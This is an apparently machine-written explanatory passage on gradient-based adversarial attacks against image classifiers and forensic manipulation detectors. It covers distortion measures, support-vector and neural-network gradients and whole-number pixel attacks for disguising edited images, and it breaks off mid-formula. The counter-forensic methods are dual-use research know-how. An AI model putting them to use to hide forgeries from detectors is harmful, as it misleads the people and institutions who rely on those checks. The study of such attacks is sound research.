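# Gradient-Based Attacks on Image Classifiers, and Why Rounding and Compression Erase Small Perturbations

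## Images, classifiers and the measurement of an attack

An image classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign each image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "zebra" or "street sign". A gradient-based attack makes a small, calculated change to an image so that the classifier picks the wrong class. The attacker computes the gradient of the classifier's output, which lists how strongly the output responds to each pixel, and brightens or darkens the pixels accordingly. Researchers call the change a perturbation and the altered image an adversarial example. Perturbations are computed as real numbers, often smaller than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, so rounding the pixel values to save the image can erase them before the image reaches the classifier. Compression, which many images go through when people save or share them, can also erase them.

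Before such attacks were used on images, researchers showed in 2004 how to evade the linear classifiers in spam filters. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2025), two groups independently found in 2013 that following a gradient also works against neural networks. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), whose paper *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* was first presented in 2013, wanted to know how well malware detectors withstand a determined opponent. The other group, around Christian Szegedy, was trying to visualise what neural networks learn. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field, Szegedy's group expected that only visible changes to the objects or the background would alter a network's answer, but found that almost imperceptible changes were enough.

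### Pixels, scores and gradients

An 8-bit image file stores each pixel value as a whole number of grey levels, from 0 (black) to 255 (full brightness). A greyscale picture has one value per pixel and a colour picture has three, for red, green and blue. Most of the mathematics does not depend on the arrangement in rows and columns, so Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, treat an image as a list x of n whole numbers. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, a common input size for networks that classify photographs, has n = 3 × 299² = 268,203.

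Neural networks usually work with small real numbers, so the software first divides every pixel value by 255 to scale it to between 0 and 1 (some implementations use −1 to 1). Each value can still be only one of 256 numbers, spaced 1/255 apart on the 0-to-1 scale. A perturbation size of "8/255" in a research paper therefore means 8 grey levels.

The simplest classifier to analyse has two classes and computes a single real number, the score g(x). Biggio and colleagues, for instance, label a file malicious when g(x) is zero or more and legitimate when it is negative. The inputs with g(x) = 0 form the decision boundary. A network with many classes instead outputs a probability for each class and predicts the most probable one. These probabilities can be reduced to a single score, the logarithm of the true class's probability minus the logarithm of the highest probability among the other classes.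 This score is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. At a score of −2, the true class has e⁻² times the probability of the predicted class, or about 14% of it. An attacked image's margin is how far past the boundary it lies on this scale.

The gradient of the score is a list of n derivatives, one per pixel value. The j-th entry is the rate at which the score rises as pixel value j increases. For a small perturbation δ,

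g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + δ₁·∂g/∂x₁ + … + δₙ·∂g/∂xₙ.

For a linear classifier, g(x) = w·x + b, the formula is exact and the gradient is the weight vector w at every image. For a neural network, the formula holds only near x, so most attacks take many short steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

Invisible changes to an image can have a large effect on the score because the small effects of many pixel values add up. Suppose that every derivative has a size of 0.0001 per grey level, some positive and some negative, in an image with 268,203 values. An attacker who uses the gradient to shift every value by one grey level in the direction that lowers the score will lower it by 268,203 × 0.0001, or about 27. Random shifts of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.05, because their effects mostly cancel.

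### Two forms of the attacker's problem

An attacker wants a wrong decision and a small change, and more of one generally costs some of the other. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, distinguish two ways of turning this into a well-defined problem. The first fixes the outcome and looks for the smallest distortion:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to: the classifier's decision on x + δ is wrong.

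The second fixes the distortion and looks for the greatest effect:

minimise g(x + δ) subject to: ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖ measures the perturbation's size and ε is the attacker's budget. In both cases the altered pixel values must also stay between 0 and 255. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of gradient-based attacks, calls the two families minimum-norm and fixed-budget. Either kind of attack can be untargeted, where any wrong class will do, or targeted, where the attacker wants one particular class. With a two-class detector, untargeted and targeted attacks are the same because each image has only one wrong class.

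For a linear classifier, the best perturbations for the two problems differ only in length, provided that size means Euclidean length and no pixel value runs into the limits of 0 and 255. Both point straight along −w. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary has length g(x)/‖w‖, and a budget of ε lowers the score by ε‖w‖. There is no such formula for neural networks. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, note that iterative solvers can return a perturbation that works, but its size is only an upper bound on the smallest possible size.

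Biggio and colleagues argue that an attack should not stop as soon as the image crosses the decision boundary, because the defender could then undo it by moving the decision threshold slightly. They recommend pushing the score as low as possible within a maximum distance. *Wild Patterns* calls it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. It argues that minimal perturbations are useful for studying how sensitive a classifier is, but that an attacker who can change the image more would do so to make the misclassification more confident. Rounding and compression can also undo a minimal attack, because an image on the boundary has no margin to absorb the changes they make.

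### Measuring distortion

Let e be the difference between the attacked and the original image, with entries e₁ to eₙ in grey levels. The mean squared error is the average of the squared entries, and three common measures of distortion follow:

- Root-mean-square distortion is the square root of the mean squared error. Bonnet and colleagues use this measure, which equals the Euclidean length of e divided by √n.
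- The largest change is the greatest absolute value among the entries.
- Peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, is 10 log₁₀(255² / mean squared error), in decibels (dB). Higher values mean less distortion.

If an attack changes every pixel value by 1, the mean squared error is 1 and the PSNR is 10 log₁₀(65,025) = 48.13 dB. If it changes only 20% of the values by 1, the mean squared error falls to 0.2 and the PSNR rises to 55.12 dB. The table adds two cases, using the image size from above.

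| Change to a 299 × 299 colour image | Mean squared error | Root-mean-square distortion | Largest change | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 42.11 dB |
| Every value by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 48.13 dB |
| 20% of values by 1 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 1 | 55.12 dB |
| A single value by 100 | 0.037 | 0.19 | 100 | 62.42 dB |

The single altered value in the last row is the mildest of the four changes by PSNR but by far the most severe by largest change. An attack designed to keep one measure low may therefore score badly on another.

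Units also cause confusion, because many papers report the Euclidean length of the perturbation on the 0-to-1 scale without dividing by √n. The same visible change then gives a larger number on a larger image. Multiplying by 255 and dividing by √n converts this length to root-mean-square grey levels. Zhang and colleagues set a low-distortion limit of 1 for photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. With 268,203 values per image, that limit is about 0.49 grey levels, less than half of the smallest step a file can record.

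None of these numbers measures what a person would notice. Zhang and colleagues describe such norms as weak measures of visibility, and see limits even in structural similarity, a more elaborate index meant to follow human perception. They suggest that judging visibility may be as hard as classifying images. The measures are still useful for comparing attacks on the same images, but a given decibel value does not guarantee that people will not notice the change.

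### Success rate and the success–distortion curve

The success rate is the share of attacked images that the classifier misclassifies as the attacker intended. Papers differ on whether to count images that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack. Zhang and colleagues exclude them, so the success rate starts at zero, while Cinà and colleagues include them, so the rate at zero distortion equals the classifier's ordinary error rate.

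A success rate means little without the distortion needed to achieve it. Average distortion can mislead too, because researchers can compute it only over the images where the attack worked. For example, Zhang and colleagues ran one attack on handwritten digits for 20 steps and for 100 steps. The average distortion was almost the same, at 1.40 and 1.41 on their scale, but the shorter run succeeded on 82% of the images and the longer one on all of them. The shorter run's average left out the difficult images, which need larger perturbations.

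The solution is to report how the success rate varies with distortion. The evaluator records the distortion at which the attack succeeds on each image, then plots, for every distortion d, the share of all images on which the attack succeeds with a distortion below d. Zhang and colleagues, and later Bonnet and colleagues, call this curve the operating characteristic. Minimum-norm attacks give the distortion for each image directly. With a fixed-budget attack, the evaluator has to run it at many budgets and keep the smallest successful distortion for each image, as a real attacker with access to the classifier would. The right-hand end of the curve gives the overall success rate, and the distortion at which the curve passes 50% is the median an attacker needs. In the handwritten-digit example, the curves distinguish the two runs at a distortion of 2, where their success rates are 70% and 87%.

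Comparing classifiers at a single distortion can also misrank them, since one may resist small perturbations well but fail quickly as the perturbations grow. Scionis and colleagues found this to be common among classifiers trained to resist attacks. When they moved the distortion budget away from the value that a popular benchmark uses, 17 of the classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs, shifted by at least five places in a ranking based on Euclidean distance.

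A low success rate on the curve may mean that the classifier is robust or that the attack was badly programmed, and the plot alone doesn't show which. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found five programming errors, along with versions of the same attack that gave inconsistent results. Their benchmark therefore uses, for each image, the smallest distortion that any of the attacks achieved. Results also depend on whether the experimenter rounds the images before feeding them back to the classifier. Zhang and colleagues measure distortion on rounded images, on the grounds that an adversarial image is meant to be stored or sent as an image. A curve drawn from unrounded values can include successes from perturbations that no 8-bit file could store.

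### What the attacker knows and controls

Biggio and colleagues defined two levels of knowledge that remain in use. With perfect knowledge, the attacker has the trained classifier and can compute its exact gradient. With limited knowledge, the attacker knows what kind of classifier it is and which features it uses (the quantities it computes from an input), but has neither the trained parameters nor the training data. The attacker can still collect similar data, label it by querying the real classifier if possible, train a substitute on it and compute the substitute's gradient. The attack then depends on transfer, meaning that a perturbation computed on the substitute also works on the real classifier. NIST uses the terms white-box for full knowledge, black-box for little or no knowledge beyond the ability to submit queries, and grey-box for everything in between.

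Researchers make the strong assumption that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier because it gives the worst case for the defender. This assumption does not imply that the attacker controls the numbers that enter the classifier. Bonnet and colleagues illustrate this with an attacker who rebuilds a social network's image tagger in a garage. The attacker can feed any real numbers into the copy, but has to upload a file in a format that the platform reads to fool the tagger in service.

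Attacks also differ in timing. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters only the images submitted to a trained classifier. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training, for example by inserting mislabelled images, so that the classifier learns a faulty rule. NIST treats backdoor attacks as a mixture of the two, because the attacker plants a pattern during training and later adds it to the images to be misclassified. The gradient-based perturbations described here are evasion attacks.

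### The forensic setting

Much of the evidence on rounding and compression comes from image forensics, the study of an image's origin and processing history from the image alone. The field relies on the traces left by each stage of capture and processing. *Machine Learning Techniques for Image Forensics in Adversarial Setting* (Nowroozi, 2020) gives several examples: a camera sensor adds its own noise pattern, resizing interpolates between pixels, and a second JPEG compression distorts the statistics left by the first. Analysts once looked for such traces with hand-built statistical tests. *A Survey of Machine Learning Techniques in Adversarial Image Forensics* (Nowroozi, Dehghantanha and colleagues, 2020) describes the move to learned detectors, first support-vector machines using expert-designed features, then neural networks that learn features from the pixels.

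A forensic detector classifies an image as pristine or manipulated. Calling a pristine image manipulated is a false alarm, and calling a manipulated image pristine is a missed detection, which is what the forger wants. In Nowroozi's account, the forger starts from an image that carries traces of editing and ideally adds the smallest distortion that moves it across the detector's boundary to the pristine side. Keeping the distortion small helps the picture still look right. It also matters because attempts to hide manipulation leave traces of their own, which a second detector can look for. The traces of editing are faint, often just slight statistical regularities among neighbouring pixels, so a very small perturbation can be enough to hide them.

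## Gradient attacks on support-vector detectors

Many learned forensic detectors are support-vector machines, which score an input by comparing it with a small set of stored training examples. The score has a short formula, so anyone who has the detector can compute its gradient exactly. Turning that gradient into an altered image is harder, because most of these detectors work on statistics of the image rather than its pixels, and the attacker must find whole-number pixel values that produce suitable statistics.

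### The decision function and its gradient

A support-vector machine takes as input a feature vector v, a list of numbers describing the image. In its simplest form it separates two classes with a flat boundary, w·v + b = 0, and training places this boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The weight vector that results is a weighted sum of training examples,

w = Σ αᵢyᵢvᵢ,

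where yᵢ is +1 if example i is a manipulated image and −1 if it is pristine, and αᵢ is a weight found in training. Most of the weights are zero, because examples well away from the boundary on the correct side do not affect its position. The examples with non-zero weights are the support vectors. Chen, Tondi and colleagues (2018), in *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection*, trained four detectors on 2,800 images each and ended up with only 59 to 71 support vectors per detector.

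With this w, the score becomes Σ αᵢyᵢ(v·vᵢ) + b, which depends on v only through its inner products with the support vectors. Replacing the inner product with another measure of similarity, called a kernel, allows the boundary to curve. The general decision function is

g(v) = Σ αᵢyᵢk(v, vᵢ) + b.

After training, everything in this formula is fixed except v. The gradient is therefore the same weighted sum, with each kernel replaced by its derivative:

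∇g(v) = Σ αᵢyᵢ∇k(v, vᵢ).

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, work this out for three common kernels.

| Kernel | k(v, vᵢ) | ∇k(v, vᵢ) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | v·vᵢ | vᵢ |
| Polynomial | (v·vᵢ + c)ᵖ | p(v·vᵢ + c)ᵖ⁻¹ vᵢ |
| RBF | exp(−γ‖v − vᵢ‖²) | −2γ exp(−γ‖v − vᵢ‖²)(v − vᵢ) |

The linear kernel is the inner product of v and vᵢ, so its derivative is vᵢ and the weighted sum of the derivatives is w at every point. The polynomial kernel adds a constant c to the inner product and raises the result to a power p, so its derivative is vᵢ multiplied by p(v·vᵢ + c)^(p−1). The radial basis function (RBF) kernel equals 1 when v coincides with a support vector and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. The derivative of its exponent is −2γ(v − vᵢ), which points from v towards the support vector. An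 attacker who follows the negative gradient of g therefore moves away from nearby manipulated examples and towards nearby pristine ones.

A case with two features shows how well a single step works. Let the support vectors be (1, 0), which is positive, and (0, 0), which is negative, with both weights and γ equal to 1 and b = 0. Then

g(v) = exp(−‖v − (1, 0)‖²) − exp(−‖v‖²).

The boundary is the line where both distances are equal, at a first coordinate of 0.5. An attack starts at (0.8, 0), where the score is 0.961 − 0.527, or about 0.43. The slope along the first coordinate is 2 × 0.2 × 0.961 + 2 × 0.8 × 0.527, or about 1.23, and the slope along the second is zero. If g were linear, the score would reach zero after a move to the left of 0.43/1.23, or about 0.35. That step ends near (0.45, 0), just across the true boundary.

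The step overshoots because g gets steeper along the way, and the score at the new point is about −0.08 instead of zero. A second linearised step from there moves back to about 0.5002, which is slightly on the wrong side of the boundary for the attacker. A linear kernel with the same support vectors and b = −0.5 has the same boundary, and a single step from (0.8, 0) lands exactly on it.

### Staying near legitimate examples

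Gradient descent can also move the input in the wrong direction. If the attacker starts at (2, 0) in the same two-feature example, the score is about 0.35 and the slope is about −0.66, so descent moves the input right, away from both support vectors. The score then shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative, so the attacker never reaches the boundary. With an RBF kernel, this can happen wherever the input lies on the far side of the manipulated examples.

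Biggio and colleagues describe this problem more generally. A classifier's score means little in regions without training data, yet the gradient may lead there. The path can end on a flat stretch where the input still counts as malicious. If the attacker is working with an estimated copy of the classifier, the path can also end at a point that fools the copy but not the original. Their remedy is to add a term that rewards closeness to known legitimate examples. The attacker minimises

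E(v) = g(v) − (λ/n) Σ exp(−d(v, vᵢ)/h),

where the sum runs over n examples that the classifier accepts as legitimate and d is a measure of distance. The sum is an estimate of how densely such examples lie around v. The bandwidth h sets how far each example's influence reaches, and λ sets the weight of the whole term. Because the term makes the attacked input imitate legitimate ones, they also call it a mimicry term.

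In the two-feature example, one legitimate example at (0, 0) is enough to fix the problem, using squared distance, h = 4 and λ = 2. At (2, 0), the added term contributes a slope of about 0.74, which changes the total slope from −0.66 to about +0.07. Descent now moves left, and the slope stays positive up to the boundary.

The attack takes steps of fixed length against the gradient of E. If a step lands too far from the original input, the attacker moves the point back to the edge of the permitted region. The attack stops when E no longer falls appreciably.

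Biggio and colleagues demonstrated the effect on images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. They trained a linear support-vector machine on 100 examples to distinguish 3s from 7s, then altered a 3 until the machine classified it as a 7. Each step changed the image by 10 grey levels in total, and the attack could run for up to 500 steps, for a maximum change of 5,000 grey levels. That is enough to switch about 20 pixels from black to full brightness, so the changes were easily visible. Without the density term, the score fell quickly and the classifier reliably labelled the image a 7, but it looked little like one. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly and the result looked like a mixture of the two digits.

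The density term therefore leaves less of the permitted change for evading the detector, since some of it goes toward resemblance. Biggio and colleagues also attacked detectors of malicious PDF files that used keyword counts as features. Without the term, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear detector. With the term, attacks on linear detectors were less successful. This is unsurprising, because a linear score has no flat regions to avoid and its gradient already gives the best direction everywhere. The term is more useful against detectors with curved boundaries.

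The PDF experiment also required whole-number steps because its features were keyword counts. Adding keywords was easy, but removing them risked corrupting the file, so the attacker could only raise the counts. In such cases, Biggio and colleagues suggest changing the feature with the largest gradient entry among those with a permitted change, and skipping changes that would raise E. Against a linear detector, the attack added the keyword with the largest weight until its count reached a cap of 100, then moved to the keyword with the next largest weight.

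### Attacking features and attacking pixels

In both of these experiments the attacker could set the features more or less directly. The digit classifier's features were the pixel values divided by 255, and adding a keyword to a PDF raised the corresponding count by one. An image-forensic detector usually has an extra stage, a function f that computes the feature vector v = f(I) from the image I. This gives two different attacks:

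- A feature-domain attack looks for the closest feature vector v′ with g(v′) ≤ 0.
- A pixel-domain attack looks for the closest image I′ with g(f(I′)) ≤ 0.

Only the pixel-domain attack produces a picture that the attacker can submit. How much the two problems differ depends on f. Lorch, Schirrmacher and colleagues (2023), in *On the Security of the One-and-a-Half-Class Classifier*, note that if f is invertible, an attacker can alter the features and convert them back into pixels. Some detectors that work on an image's frequency coefficients have an invertible f. If f is differentiable but not invertible, the chain rule carries the gradient of g back to the pixels. The features in the next example allow neither method.

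### SPAM features

SPAM stands for subtractive pixel adjacency matrix and has nothing to do with unwanted email. Researchers designed the features for steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images, and forensic analysts later adopted them. The standard set has 686 features. Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi (2019), in *Improving the Security of Image Manipulation Detection*, describe the calculation for a greyscale image:

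1. Subtract from each pixel its neighbour, separately in eight directions: left, right, up, down and the four diagonals. This removes most of the picture's content and leaves the fine differences.
2. Truncate the differences, so that anything above 3 becomes 3 and anything below −3 becomes −3. Seven values remain.
3. Count how often each combination of three consecutive differences occurs. There are 7³ = 343 combinations.
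4. Merge the counts that symmetry makes equivalent. One set of 343 remains for the horizontal and vertical directions and another for the diagonals, which makes 686.

In a row of five pixels with values 120, 121, 121, 125 and 124, subtracting each pixel's right-hand neighbour from the pixel gives −1, 0, −4 and 1. Truncation changes these to −1, 0, −3 and 1. The row therefore adds one to the count for (−1, 0, −3) and one to the count for (0, −3, 1).

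Editing changes such counts across the whole picture. For example, a median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which tends to produce more runs of equal neighbours and so raises the count for (0, 0, 0). In tests by Chen and colleagues, support-vector machines that learned these shifts from SPAM features made no errors on 600 test images, either for median filtering or for adaptive histogram equalisation, which strengthens local contrast.

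A feature-domain attack on such a detector is straightforward, since the RBF gradient gives the direction in which to shift all 686 numbers. But the shifted vector may not belong to any image. Counts cannot be negative or fractional, and they constrain one another. Within a row, the last two differences of one combination are the first two of the next, so raising the count for (−1, 0, −3) also requires more combinations that begin with (0, −3), except at the row's end. A gradient step in 686 dimensions does not account for these constraints. Even if a matching image exists, the features do not identify it, because many images have the same counts.

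The chain rule does not help either, since a count does not vary smoothly with a pixel. In the five-pixel row, raising 125 to 126 changes the last two differences from −4 and 1 to −5 and 2. Truncation hides the first change, but the second moves one combination from (0, −3, 1) to (0, −3, 2). As a pixel varies between whole-number values, the counts stay constant except for jumps where a difference passes from one of the seven bins to another. Their derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so an attacker who multiplies the exact gradient of g by this derivative gets zero for every pixel.

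One way around the problem is to split the attack into two stages. In *Counter-forensics in machine learning based forgery detection*, Marra, Poggi and colleagues (2015) altered forged images by changing the small local patterns that a detector counts. Lorch and colleagues describe the method as finding a feature vector that fools the detector, then searching for pixels that produce it. Marra and colleagues found it quite effective, especially with good prior knowledge of the detector. However, the attacker has little control over pixel distortion while choosing the features.

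### Moving one feature towards a reference image

An attacker can also get around the missing derivative by changing a pixel slightly, running the calculation again and recording the difference. Iuliani, Rossetto and colleagues (2014), in *Image counter-forensics based on feature injection*, used this approach before anyone applied it to support-vector machines with SPAM features. They considered detectors that compute a single number f from an image and decide by its value. The attacker picks an authentic reference image y and alters the forged image x until f has the same value for both. The attacker must be able to obtain f for any chosen image, but doesn't need to know how the detector calculates f or where its threshold lies.

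The attacker minimises |f(z) − f(y)| over images z, starting from x and keeping every pixel within 5 grey levels of its value in x. To estimate the gradient, the attacker raises each pixel in turn by a small amount and measures the effect. One gradient for a 512 by 512 image requires 262,144 measurements, and each measurement takes longer on a larger image.

Iuliani and colleagues reduced the computation by dividing the picture into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and attacking each block separately. The number of measurements per gradient stays the same, but each involves only 256 pixels. This relies on the feature of the whole image being close to the average over its blocks. For the three features they tested, the approximation's average error was between 11% and 14%.

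To compensate for this error, the attacker aims beyond the target value. Once the reassembled image has overshot, the target must lie between the original image and the overshot one. The attacker finds it by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval between two mixtures of these images. A refined version first restores the original pixels in smooth areas, where people notice changes most easily, and keeps the alterations in textured areas if possible.

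They tested the method on 100 images for each of three traces. The camera trace is a faint noise pattern specific to one sensor. The colour-interpolation trace arises because a sensor records only one colour at each pixel and the camera fills in the others. The JPEG trace is left by earlier compression, which the attacker tries to hide. They measured the detector's AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it ranks a random authentic image above a random attacked one. An AUC of 0.5 means the detector is guessing. The table compares the method with earlier attacks designed for each trace. For colour interpolation, it shows the variant of the earlier attack that causes the least distortion.

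| Trace | PSNR | AUC | PSNR, earlier attack | AUC, earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 54.30 dB | 0.51 | 63.36 dB | 0.56 |
| Colour interpolation | 51.70 dB | 0.51 | 49.66 dB | 0.98 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 42.77 dB | 0.59 | 41.69 dB | 0.78 |
| JPEG, quality 40 | 38.13 dB | 0.69 | 40.63 dB | 0.80 |

The general method was better than the specialised ones at fooling all three detectors, though it caused more distortion for sensor noise and heavy JPEG compression. Against it, the detectors of sensor noise and colour interpolation did no better than chance, but the JPEG detector remained partly effective. These results apply to detectors that rely on one number. A support-vector machine with 686 interacting features is harder to attack, because matching any single feature still leaves evidence in the other 685. The bisection also mixes two images in arbitrary proportions, which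 generally produces fractional pixel values.

### A pixel-domain attack in whole numbers

Chen, Tondi and colleagues (2017), in *A gradient-based pixel-domain attack against SVM detection of global image manipulations*, addressed both problems. Their attack measures the effect of each pixel on the support-vector machine's output instead of on a feature, so all 686 features count according to their influence on the decision. It also changes pixels only by whole grey levels. Lorch and colleagues and Barni and colleagues, who both reused the attack, describe how it works:

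1. Raise one pixel by one grey level, recompute the features and the detector's output, and record how much the output changed. Put the pixel back and repeat for every other pixel. The recorded changes form an estimate of the gradient.
2. Rank the pixels by the size of their effect.
3. Starting from the top of the ranking, shift pixels by one grey level in the direction that favours a "pristine" decision. Search for the smallest number of shifted pixels that changes the decision.
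4. If shifting 20% of the pixels is not enough, apply a limited set of shifts, estimate the gradient again from the altered image and continue.

The attack shifts each selected pixel by a fixed amount, and the attacker adjusts how many pixels to shift. Ordinary gradient descent would move every pixel by an amount proportional to its gradient entry, usually a fraction of a grey level. Since the attacked image contains only whole numbers, the attacker can save it in an uncompressed format without losing anything. *Pixel-domain Adversarial Examples Against CNN-based Manipulation Detectors* (Tondi, 2018) later extended the approach to neural networks.

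The limit on the share of pixels matters because each measurement applies to a single pixel. SPAM features record relations between neighbours, so shifting one pixel alters the effect of shifting the pixels next to it. The ranking therefore becomes less reliable as the attacker shifts more pixels at once. Lorch and colleagues tested different shares on a detector that combines several support-vector machines. Smaller shares caused less distortion, but lowering the share from 20% to 0.1% raised the average number of rounds from 1 to 29, and the attack sometimes got stuck before it changed the decision.

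Chen and colleagues tested the attack on detectors of histogram stretching, adaptive histogram equalisation and median filtering. It changed the decision in every case, and the attacked images had a PSNR between 50 and 70 dB. It also worked when they trained the attacker's copy of the detector on different images from those used to train the real one. The mean squared error is about 0.65 at 50 dB and about 0.0065 at 70 dB, the latter equivalent to shifting one pixel in 150 by one grey level. One round that shifts 20% of the pixels by one grey level gives 55.12 dB, so images below that value must have needed more than one round.

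### How reliably the attack works, and at what cost

The clearest baseline comes from a 2018 study by Chen and colleagues, which is mainly about a defence that conceals which features a detector uses. Before applying the defence, they attacked ordinary detectors that used all 686 features and an RBF kernel. The four tasks were detecting adaptive histogram equalisation and detecting median filters with windows of 3, 5 and 7 pixels. They used greyscale photographs reduced to a quarter of their original width and height, with 1,400 for training and 600 for testing.

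Without an attack, the detectors missed none of the 600 manipulated images in any task. After either a pixel-domain or a feature-domain attack, they missed all 600. The pixel-domain attack stopped at the decision boundary, with an average PSNR of 54.5 dB for histogram equalisation and 56.4 to 56.8 dB for the median filters. These values correspond to shifting between a seventh and a quarter of the pixels by one grey level. The feature-domain attack's distortion has no such interpretation, because Chen and colleagues could not readily map the altered feature vectors back to images.

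Barni and colleagues obtained similar results in a separate study of 100 manipulated images per task. Every attack on an ordinary two-class support-vector machine succeeded in a single round. On average the attack changed 9.5% of the pixels to hide resizing, 12.3% to hide histogram equalisation and 15.1% to hide median filtering.

The attacker in these experiments had perfect knowledge of the detector and no fixed limit on distortion. Barni and colleagues argue that a targeted attack with perfect knowledge always succeeds, so they compare detectors by the distortion needed to fool them. By that measure, SPAM-based detectors are weak. Very small changes fool them, even though their features have no useful derivative and the attacker can use only whole-number pixel values.

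The main drawback is computing time. Every round needs one evaluation of the detector per pixel, or 825,440 evaluations for an image of 1,072 by 770 pixels, the size that Barni and colleagues used. Shortcuts are possible because each combination of three differences spans only four pixels in a line, so changing one pixel affects just a few of the counts. Even so, Chen and colleagues needed about two hours per image on a four-core computer. At that rate, attacking 600 images takes 50 days. Two hours is practical for a forger with one picture to disguise, but it limits how thoroughly researchers can test such detectors.

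Lorch and colleagues later found a much faster way to compute the gradient. Their program computes the features exactly when it scores an image, but for the gradient it replaces the strict counting with a smooth version, in which each group of neighbouring pixels contributes partly to several counts. The smooth version has a useful derivative, so one backward calculation gives the gradient for all the pixels. They combined this gradient with an attack designed for neural networks that keeps shrinking the perturbation after it has succeeded and rounds the pixels at every step.

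The comparison used 100 image patches and a resizing detector with a smaller set of 50 SPAM features. Both methods fooled an ordinary support-vector machine every time. The root-mean-square distortion averaged 0.207 grey levels for the method of Chen and colleagues and 0.193 for the new one. This difference is small compared with the variation between images, so the older attack performed almost as well as the new one.

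The better gradient made the older attack less effective, so it did not account for the new attack's improvement. When Lorch and colleagues inserted it into the older attack, the distortion needed to fool their combined detector rose from 0.244 to 0.281, while the new attack needed 0.224. Their explanation is that the older attack moves pixels by a full grey level and measures the effect of exactly that step. A derivative describes the effect of a much smaller step, so when features change in jumps, it can poorly predict the effect of a full grey-level step.

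## Gradient attacks on neural networks

A neural network that takes pixels as input has no counting stage like the one in SPAM features, and each operation between the pixels and the score has a derivative almost everywhere. An attacker who has the network can therefore calculate the exact gradient instead of measuring the effect of one pixel at a time. This takes a fraction of a second, so it is practical to attack thousands of images and refine each perturbation over many steps.

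### Backpropagation to the pixels

A network computes its output in layers, each of which forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function to each sum. The most common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Running an image through all the layers is called a forward pass. Backpropagation goes through the layers in reverse, using the chain rule at each layer to turn derivatives with respect to its outputs into derivatives with respect to its inputs. The first layer's inputs are the pixels, so backpropagation ends with derivatives with respect to the pixels.

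Take a network with two pixels, two ReLU units and one score:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), g = 3h₁ − h₂.

For the image (2, 1), the forward pass gives h₁ = 4, h₂ = 1 and g = 11. The backward pass starts with the derivatives of g with respect to h₁ and h₂, which are 3 and −1. Both sums are positive, so the ReLU leaves these derivatives unchanged. Multiplying them by each pixel's weights and adding the products gives 3 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 2 for x₁ and 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 for x₂. Raising x₂ by 0.1 does raise the score by 0.7.

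The backward pass uses the same weights as the forward pass and needs about as many multiplications. The complete gradient therefore takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes, however many pixels the image has. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, the pixel-by-pixel estimate used against support-vector machines would need 268,203 evaluations, more than 130,000 times the computation of backpropagation.

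The attacker also has to choose which output to differentiate. A network with many classes computes a raw score zₖ for each class, called a logit, then converts the logits to probabilities, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ). The score g defined earlier equals the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the others. Many attackers instead try to increase the loss that training reduces, J = −log p, where p is the true class's probability. The derivative of J with respect to the true class's logit is −(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is close to 1. Attacks that use J therefore usually discard the gradient's length and keep only its direction or the signs of its components.

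### Why tiny changes add up

For a linear score g(x) = w·x + b, a perturbation of length L changes the score by L‖w‖cos θ, where θ is the angle between the perturbation and w. The gradient is w, so a step along it has cos θ = 1. For a random direction in n dimensions, the squared cosines with the n perpendicular axes add up to 1 and are equal on average, so each averages 1/n and a typical cosine is about 1/√n in size. The step along the gradient therefore moves the score about √n times as much as a typical random step of the same length. For n = 3 × 299² = 268,203, the factor is about 518, which matches, up to rounding, the ratio between the score changes of 27 and 0.05 in the earlier example.

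In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) apply the same argument to perturbations with a limit on the largest change to any input value. This limit stays the same as the image gets larger, while the perturbation's effect grows in proportion to n, the number of input values.

Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack, even when used in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with added random noise of the same size as their attack. The network still misclassified 86.2% of attacked digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

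### Attacks with a fixed budget

Szegedy's group had found adversarial examples by solving a full optimisation problem for each image. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted something fast enough to use during training. Their fast gradient sign method computes one gradient and takes one step:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇J(x)).

The sign function turns each positive entry of the gradient into +1 and each negative one into −1, so every pixel value moves by the full ε even if its derivative is small. This raises the loss the most when J is linear and the limit applies to the largest change, because moving one pixel less does not allow another to move more. For a targeted attack, the attacker steps in the direction that lowers the loss of the desired class. If ε is a whole number of grey levels, the attacked pixel values are whole numbers too.

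With ε at about 64 grey levels, this single step made a linear digit classifier misclassify 99.9% of test images. The perturbation is visible, but people can still read the digits. A single step is less reliable on photographs. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, gives error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet for ε from 2 to 32 grey levels. Increasing ε sixteenfold made little difference, as expected if the gradient at the original image describes the loss only near that image.

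Kurakin and colleagues addressed this by taking several short steps of size α and recomputing the gradient after each one. Starting from y₀ = x, the rule is

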